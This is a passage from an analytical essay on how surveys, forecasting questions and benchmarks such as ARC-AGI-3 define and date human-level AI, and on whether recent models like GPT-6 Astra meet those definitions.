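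Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and computer work when they read "tasks", but their own suggestions for the last occupations to be automated are evidence against this. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare, with 56, was the only one of the top five that involves much manual work.

Finally, people may have thought about when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction not to. This mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the full automation estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question told people to ignore deployment. Language models wrote most of the review's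 first draft, but the people who checked it had more time than someone filling in a questionnaire.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers combined the answers. They fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and then averaged the curves, so 2116 is not the date that a typical respondent gave. Suppose 40% of respondents think full automation will never happen. The average reaches 50% only when the other 60% of respondents are at:

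0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 83%

A minority of firm sceptics can therefore push the combined date back by decades. Half of the respondents also gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their forecasts beyond 2073 are extrapolated. At the 10% mark, where this matters much less, the two dates are 2027 and 2037. The wording clearly changes the forecast, but 69 years is an unreliable estimate of how much.

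Forecasts can differ widely even when they use the same definition. In one survey, half of the respondents gave the years in which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the probability for each. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. A 17-year gap between two surveys could therefore come from how the question was asked rather than from the definition.

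### Easier definitions in other surveys

Müller and Bostrom's 2012-13 polls set a much easier target, since their version of HLMI needed only to match a typical human in most professions. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided the phrase "human-level" because it is hard to pin down and "generates resistance" among some experts, which could have biased the results. Even so, one expert replied that they couldn't tell what a "typical human" was, and Müller and Bostrom came to think they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

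The survey went to 549 people, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The 50% date is 21 years earlier than in the 2016 survey, which used the stricter definition. You would expect a looser definition to give an earlier date, but the comparison isn't fair, because 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI. Their median 50% date was 2040, while the median among the 29 most-cited AI researchers who replied was 2050.

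The two surveys also summarised their answers differently. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is the middle answer, and the average of the same answers is 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and one person who did so would raise the average of 170 answers by about 17 years:

(5000 − 2040) / 170 ≈ 17

So the choice between a median and an average moved the date by 41 years, about twice the difference between the two surveys.

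Asking the same people about several events is more informative. Müller and Bostrom mention a 2009 poll that did this with 21 people at an AGI conference. Their median dates were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, so the choice of event changed the forecast by up to 15 years. The poll was tiny, and its Turing test date was about 15 years too late if Jones and Bergen's 2025 result counts as a pass.

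At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, only 19% of voters expected machines to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" within 50 years, and 41% said it would never happen. But on another question, 49% thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The second question was about knowing how to build a simulation rather than building one, and fewer people voted on it. Still, the word "every" in the first question probably put many voters off.

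### The newest expert survey

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AGI. The panel included AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and others. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI in a way that settles many of the choices older surveys left open. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

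The professionals' performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better AI tools. The allowance for cost probably matters little. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate that Roodman and Bye found on benchmarks, a system would go from costing five times as much as a person to costing the same in under eight months.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

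The date of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To get an overall chance of 50%, the chance on the assumption that it does happen has to reach:

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. (The calculation treats the medians as if they were one person's opinions, which is only approximately right.)

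The experts surveyed in 2026 gave a date about ten years later than the 2047 from 2023, even though their definition leaves out physical work and allows failure on a tenth of tasks and five times the cost. The 90th percentile is a stricter standard than "human workers", but it seems unlikely to offset those three differences. The dates more likely differ because the two surveys asked different people in different ways. That makes the random assignment in the 2023 survey especially useful, despite its faults.

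Strictly, the panel's question is also about what panellists will say. The organisers corrected their wording on a similar question in late 2025, after readers pointed out that "23% of panellists will say this happened" doesn't mean there is a 23% chance of it happening. A 2022 forecasting tournament relied on one person's judgement, asking how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI existed. Leaving the decision to people guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict how those people will judge the technology as well as how it will develop.

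### Old predictions in one pile

People made most past predictions in books, papers and interviews rather than surveys, each in their own words. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database, compiled for MIRI, of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. They counted 95 as predictions of when AI would arrive, and gave each a single "median AI" date. By "AI" they meant a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

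Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. They also found that experts disagreed considerably with each other, and concluded that nobody had shown much skill at forecasting the date.

According to *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts later edited the same data to remove duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, some entries collected in a biased way, and some that didn't seem to be about general AI. It also added a few missing entries, for a total of 65.

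AI Impacts then recoded the dates. Armstrong and Sotala's method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded up to two dates for each statement: the earliest year in which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year in which the speaker implied that it was less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "We won't have it in 2050" gives only the second. This method can also misrepresent a speaker's view, because "AI will obviously exist by 3000" is recorded as 3000 even if the speaker expects AI much sooner.

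| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala's dates, 95 predictions | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong and Sotala's dates, after AI Impacts' changes | 2046 | 2030 |
| Earliest year AI is more likely than not | 2067 | 2037 |
| Latest year AI is less likely than not | 2067 | 2033 |

Removing almost a third of the predictions didn't move the median. Recoding the dates moved it by three to seven years. The means moved much further, but a few extreme predictions dominate them.

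AI Impacts made several kinds of change at once, and their effects could have cancelled out, so the median could have stayed steady even if it matters whether the predictions were about the same event. A median can also combine predictions about different events and fall on a date when nobody expects either. If half of a group expects a machine to pass the Turing test in about 2020 and the other half expects robots to do all work in about 2040, the median is about 2030.

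The original data mixed some predictions of different events. Armstrong and Sotala's examples of dated predictions include a machine passing the Turing test, which is about imitation, and AIs replacing scientists and "other thinking professions", which is about jobs and perhaps also adoption. Another example is an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and they say that paper needs careful reading to find out what would count. AI Impacts removed the clearest misfits and tidied up the dates, but it left the remaining events as they were and still describes them as "many slightly different things".

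Differing definitions weaken part of Armstrong and Sotala's case against the experts, because someone who expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029 doesn't contradict someone who expects machines to do all jobs in 2080. They also make it harder to compare groups. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may be more optimistic, or they may have an easier event in mind, and the pooled data can't show which. But differing definitions don't excuse the early predictions that were wrong by their own definitions.

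### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus tries to avoid these problems by listing tests that a system has to pass. Two well-known questions of this kind are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces the criteria for Barnett's question.

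| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Typed, at the standard of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Two hours of text, images and audio, with judges who ask hard questions to expose the machine |
| Exams | Beat 75% of pupils on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages | Average 90% on a large set of questions from many subjects |
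| Other written test | 90% on puzzles about what a word like "it" refers to | Programming problems, solved at the first attempt |
| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Robotics | None | Put together a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

Despite the names, the criteria don't require a general system to be weakly general too. A machine that could build the Ferrari and pass two hours of questioning, but failed at Montezuma's Revenge, would count as general without counting as weakly general.

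In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 3, 2027 for the weak question and November 8, 2030 for the full one. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weak question, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the full one. The full question's stricter list added about three years to the median. In late October 2025 it had added more than five and a half, with medians of October 2027 and June 2033. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the full question's median moved earlier. General language models got much better at controlling robots in 2026, which may partly explain that shift.

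Forecasts on the weak question have a longer history of large changes. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier and from 2050 in early 2020. The question was still open after January 2026 had passed.

By then, arguably only the video game was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed. He credited GPT-3 with the word puzzles, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. But the question requires a single system to pass all four. GPT-4.5 could very probably have passed the word puzzles and the SAT too, although someone would still have to show it.

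Forecasters also disagree about what would count as passing. The site's administrators looked at transcripts from past Loebner contests to decide how hard the judges' questions should be. Some forecasters have pointed out that a judge can expose any commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids, which tests the maker's rules and not the machine's ability. The SAT test requires that fewer than ten SAT exams appear in the training data. Data drawn from a large part of the web probably contains far more, though outsiders can't check, so this condition could disqualify a machine that does the maths perfectly.

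A list of tests is also harder to complete than any one item on it. If a system had an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by a certain date, and the chances were independent, it would have a 41% chance of passing all four (0.8⁴). Someone also has to run the tests and publish the results, and an AI company has little to gain from testing its system on an old Atari game. Answers to the weak question may now depend mainly on when forecasters expect someone to run the tests and publish the results.

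The full question has the opposite weakness. It asks for a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test but accepts a single demonstration, both for that test and for the robot assembly. A robot that builds the car successfully 10% of the time would be too unreliable to employ, but it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one success could satisfy the robotics test.

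### Dating something smaller

Many recent forecasts avoid the problem by predicting the date of a narrower event. A popular choice is based on the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best was an hour and a half when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

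Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has hardly any settled forecasts to learn from. Narrow questions are the obvious way to get some, because they can be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI. Epoch AI checked one set of predictions about AI in 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI could check their benchmark forecasts after a year, but will have to wait much longer to check their HLMI forecasts.

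Narrow forecasts are less useful for dating human-level AI, because someone still has to work out how the narrow target relates to it. The median expert in the 2026 survey expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but didn't expect AGI until 2050. The superforecasters' dates were 2028 and 2047. Both groups therefore expected AGI about two decades after the narrow target. Two people could agree on how long a task models will be able to complete in 2030 and still be thirty years apart on AGI, because they disagree about what would remain to be done.

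Automated AI research is a more ambitious target. If AI systems could do the work of the people who improve them, progress might speed up sharply, even if machines were still very bad at physical chores such as laundry. Someone worried about sudden change should therefore watch for automated AI research rather than human-level AI. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely a rapid acceleration would be after various hypothetical test results. Eighteen people are too few to settle anything, but the format is sensible because respondents judge directly how a narrow result should change a broader forecast.

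Some of the new targets are no easier to recognise than the old one. Some forecasters now predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. No company has to make that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which option it would prefer. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their assumptions if AI systems come to automate more than 50% of AI research. But that could mean 50% of researchers' hours, of their tasks or of the value of their results, and AI could reach those thresholds years apart. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is ambiguous in the same way.

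A chart of recent forecasts can mix different events. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) tracks how the dates given by well-known forecasters changed between 2023 and April 2026. The title refers to "all" cognitive labour, the caption to "most" of it, and the chart's heading to AGI. One of the forecasts comes from Metaculus, whose questions don't mention labour.

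The chart is more useful for following one person over time. If a forecaster means the same thing by AGI in 2023 and 2026, a change in their date reflects a change of mind about progress, even if nobody else uses the term that way. The same is true of a survey that repeats its wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier. This is evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress, even though their answers give no reliable date for either event.

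## Has human-level AI already arrived?

Some people think human-level AI has already arrived. In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which four academics at the University of California San Diego argued that current language models have general intelligence. They were Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher; Leon Bergen, a linguist; Mikhail Belkin, a data scientist; and David Danks, who works in both philosophy and data science.

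### The argument from behaviour

Chen and his co-authors think we should judge whether machines are intelligent the same way we judge people, from their behavior. We can't observe another person's intelligence directly. If a new colleague understands instructions, solves problems and learns from mistakes, we conclude that she is intelligent without examining her brain.

In the argument, as Erika Johnson summarised it for the university, general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It doesn't have to cover everything, since no individual can do every mental task. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass people.

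They then look for evidence at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level is adequate conversation, the kind a Turing test checks. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February they argued that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

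Much of this is right. A standard that demands perfection or universal skill excludes every human, and one invented reference doesn't prove that a machine is unintelligent, because people have false memories too.

The weakest step is the comparison with an individual's gaps. A bookkeeper who knows no Portuguese could learn it in a year or two, but GPT-5 could not close its gaps that way because it could not store new memories. Chen and his co-authors could answer that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he still did well on intelligence tests. But he could not have held most jobs, so even if this answer supports the claim about intelligence, it leaves open whether a machine can do what people do.

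Chen's group would probably accept that. They complain that the AI industry sets its standards by profitability, and they regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of it. If they are right, general intelligence could have arrived without affecting wages, and forecasters interested in AI's effect on work would still be waiting for that effect.

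### Are people and language models comparable?

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that the argument treats people and language models as similar black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, so nobody has a rival explanation to offer when we call a person intelligent. But engineers built the language models and know that they work by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what the models do, so to establish that a machine had general intelligence, someone would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

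Saying that a language model "predicts the next token" explains very little about how it works. Training rewards prediction, but that doesn't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, which Anthropic's researchers found out only by tracing the model's internal activity. Similarly, natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, which helps explain why people have brains but not how a person adds two numbers.

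Vannacci's standard would also leave us no grounds for calling anyone intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human remark in terms of nerve cells, since a known mechanism would then fully account for human behaviour. Vannacci might reply that people are intelligent whatever the explanation, because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But then the machine fails because it isn't human, regardless of how well anyone understands its mechanism.

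A reader of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports made a better version of the objection in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely if they know that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. Developers train language models on human writing, so fluent writing from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same writing from a person.

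This argument is good, and it considerably weakens the Turing test. It matters less for achievements that are hard to fake. For example, a proof that a computer has checked line by line is valid no matter who or what wrote it.

Another reader of the blog saw no reason to expect original proofs from language models, a prediction that others can check. The reader argued that the models learn correlations, which let them fill in the space between known examples but not go beyond it. A third reader replied that this distinction is hard to apply, because texts can differ in so many ways that almost every new input lies outside the examples in some respect.

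The prediction failed in less than a year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several results from a ten-day period, including AI proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. These results surely belong at the superhuman level that Chen and his co-authors thought machines had not reached in February.

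People still had a large part in this work. According to VentureBeat, researchers chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the results. The proofs also show only how good AI is at mathematics. Very few people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but proving it doesn't show that an AI can do everyday tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as loading a washing machine.

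### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. He was particularly impressed by its ability to operate a user's computer. In an interview he went further, saying that for him personally, "I do think we're there". A few days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

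As AGI Society pointed out, neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also had money at stake, since Brockman's company was selling the model and Huang's sells the chips such models run on. OpenAI itself was more careful. Bauschard (2026) noted in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the company made no official declaration and that Brockman was guessing how people would look back on the period, not reporting that Astra had passed a test. Sam Altman, Brockman's colleague, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

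Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Looking for such things is a fair and easy way to test the claim that Astra matches all human mental abilities.

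Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubted the claim for a different reason. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason seems to support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether AGI has arrived.

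Other researchers thought the right date was earlier or later than September 2026. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived when machines acquired language. He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that it was already here. He treats generality and level of ability as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. If "general" means only being able to attempt almost anything, AGI came years before human-level AI, and the two terms are not interchangeable.

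Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies took it up, thinks it has not arrived. He expects a truly intelligent system to need far less text and computing power than current models. His objection is to how the machine gets its results, so it has little force against a definition based on performance.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, also said that human-level AI had not arrived. He had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd objection to a claim of human-level AI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel does, and do it faster, would more than match a leading AI researcher. His complaint about creativity is more relevant, because it concerns something he can do that Astra, in his experience, can't.

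### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

Brockman's favourite evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games from ARC Prize. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reported a score of 99.9% and called the benchmark saturated, meaning scores had almost no room left to improve.

In the games described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so knowledge from books is of little use. An easy opening level teaches the basics, and later levels combine everything the player has learned.

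There are 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 of them and kept 110 private, using 55 of these to test commercial models.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 scores 25% on that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A machine that finds solutions only by trying everything will therefore score close to zero. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for a low score on another level of the same game. Later levels count for more than early ones.

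To find the baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. There, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with about ten people trying each one. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt.

This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games, but the claim is easy to misread. In the published results for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In each of two games, only two of the people who tried finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

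The baseline is also harder to match than it looks. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. A machine that scores 100% is therefore doing much better than a typical member of the public.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. On its highest reasoning setting, and with its reasoning kept between moves, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, because a machine might still need far more exploration.

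### 62.7% or 99.9%?

Astra scored 99.9% using a harness called the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long. Its best score with ARC Prize's standard harness was 62.7%. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and after each move it keeps only the notes the model wrote and discards the hidden reasoning.

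| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Different performances can produce a score like Astra's 62.7%. Astra would have scored about 63% if it had finished every level but used 26% more actions than the baseline on each, or if it had matched the baseline on 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

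OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, after its researchers investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. They found that the model had to work out the game again at every move, because the harness kept a record of its moves but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record reached 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

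ARC Prize had good reasons for keeping the harness simple. In early tests, outside researchers built a harness with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Scores achieved with such a harness mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who built it. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to use the basic interface without extra help.

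But letting a model keep its reasoning between moves is a different kind of help, because it gives the model no hints about the games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts this distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out anything made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The people who played the games also remembered their plans between moves. The fairer figure for a comparison with people is therefore 99.9%.

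The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its headline. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help from a harness in OpenAI's own experiment and reached only 38.3%, on the easier public games. On the standard harness, the best score from OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. Most of the improvement came from the model, although comparing the old 7.8% with the new 99.9% exaggerates that improvement.

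A reader of Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since nothing in nature marks off one model, or one conversation, from another. A model that loses its thoughts after each move and one that keeps them are different systems in a test, even if their weights are identical. Here, their scores differed by 37 percentage points.

Cost matters too. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At the 42% completion rate from the public games, that is:

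$12.78 / 0.42 + $5 ≈ $35 per completed game

Astra reached human level on these games at roughly ten times the human cost. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for benchmarks in general, Astra would cost the same as the human testers in about eleven months.

ARC Prize said at Astra's launch that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small, they follow fixed rules, and each has a definite way to win, which is rarely true of a job. ARC Prize had earlier drawn a firmer conclusion from machines' failure at the games. When it published its human results, it announced that AGI did not yet exist and called the data "the receipt". The two positions are consistent if passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A machine that can't learn a simple game as people do lacks a human ability, but it could gain that ability and may still lack many others.

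Developers may also have prepared for the test, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect they did for the two earlier versions. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own scheme for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt didn't mention it. For the third version, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes preparation harder but not impossible.

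### Other tests, and a bet

Astra's results vary widely across the other tests that AGI Society lists. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

For some tests, the only evidence comes from older models. AGI Society relies on earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain. The Lovelace Test is close to what Vannacci asks for. Developers can't explain in detail how their models do most things, so a generous judge would pass almost any large model. Vannacci would pass none, because the general principle behind them is known.

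The most demanding test on the list comes from a bet that Gary Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks and bet on how many AI could do by the end of 2027, treating success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a short biography without inventing anything, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Three others are writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement.

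Forrester rightly objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The pass mark doesn't fix this, because a machine may fail only two tasks and so must manage at least one of the three prize-worthy ones. Hardly any human could do eight of the ten. The bet is a reasonable way to settle an argument between Marcus and Brundage, but failing it would not show that a machine was below human level.

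When Astra came out, Marcus listed his first reactions, which a reader copied into the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet. That now looks too strict for at least two of them. Besides ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's training data ends. Another task is to turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. AI systems did a great deal of this in the autumn of 2026, although the bet requires them to do it for arbitrary proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may well be as important as a Nobel-winning discovery, but Alpöge guided the work, so it hardly meets the condition about human involvement.

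### Results since September

Astra did not stay ahead for long. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who thought Astra's score made it an AGI should now think the same of models from three companies.

Many other models fall far short of this. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 78.1% on the second set, but only 5.8% on the games. The page doesn't give the harness used for each score, and a different one might improve the games result. Even so, a model can evidently be good at finding the rule behind a few coloured grids and bad at exploring a game without examples.

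### Verdicts by definition

Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on the definition used. In the table, "untested" means that nobody has published a result showing whether a current system meets the definition.

| Definition | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent in a single domain | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 | Met |
| Turing's imitation game | Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute games | Met |
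| General intelligence as Chen and his co-authors define it | Expert results in many subjects | Met |
| Thinking as people do | Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by a method that schools don't teach | Not met |
| AI Impacts: approximately everything a human can do | No model got any laundry into the machine in a simulated test | Not met |
| HLMI (2012-13): most professions, as well as a typical human | 74% wins or ties on GDPval's office tasks, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Not met |
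| HLMI (from 2016) and full automation of labour | The best agent completed 15.8% of freelance projects | Not met |
| OpenAI's Charter: most economically valuable work | The same office and freelance results | Not met |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beat the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical tasks | The same office and freelance results | Not met |
| Harnad's Total Turing Test | Robots are slow and fail at most household tasks | Not met |
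| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Perhaps two or three partly done | Not met |
| DeepMind's Level 2, "Competent AGI" | No standard set of tasks exists | Untested |
| *A Definition of AGI*: 100% on ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with no total for newer models | Untested |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Models from 2025 did worse than six-year-olds on simple visual questions | Untested |
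| ARC Prize: learn any skill as efficiently as a human | 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which covers only small games | Untested |
| Metaculus's "weakly general" AI | Different models have probably passed three of the four tests | Untested |

The verdict on the Charter is the most debatable of these, because machines might have passed in early 2026 if judged on GDPval alone. But the Charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, and GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions. Machines also do very little of the physical work that makes up a large part of the economy.

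The conclusion about human-like thinking is based on a small model from 2024. Newer models might add numbers the way children do, though nobody has shown this, and results on one task would not be enough to decide whether a whole system thinks like a human.

Some of the untested rows would be fairly easy to fill in. Hendrycks's group could run its battery on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and a few people could spend a month searching for failures in the way Legg describes. One failure at a simple mental task would change his row to "not met", and finding none in a month would be the strongest evidence so far that minimal AGI exists.

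## Why is there no strict standard?

Researchers could pick one definition of human-level AI and keep to it, even if the choice were partly arbitrary. People usually give one of four reasons why they haven't: ability has many dimensions and no natural cut-off, different users want different things from the term, critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it, or AI companies gain from a loose or convenient meaning.

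### Many abilities and no natural cut-off

A machine's improvement has no definite threshold comparable to the boiling point of water, so people can disagree about when it has reached human level. It may pass the typical adult at translation in one year and at planning a long project eight years later, and neither date clearly marks the arrival of human-level AI.

It is also unclear what "general" means. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight things that generality can mean in machine learning. For example, a system might do many different tasks, be trainable for any task, cope with tasks unlike those in its training, or take in many kinds of data. A system can be general in one of these senses but not another. A program that only sorts text, pictures and sound into "spam" and "not spam" accepts many kinds of data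 but does one task.

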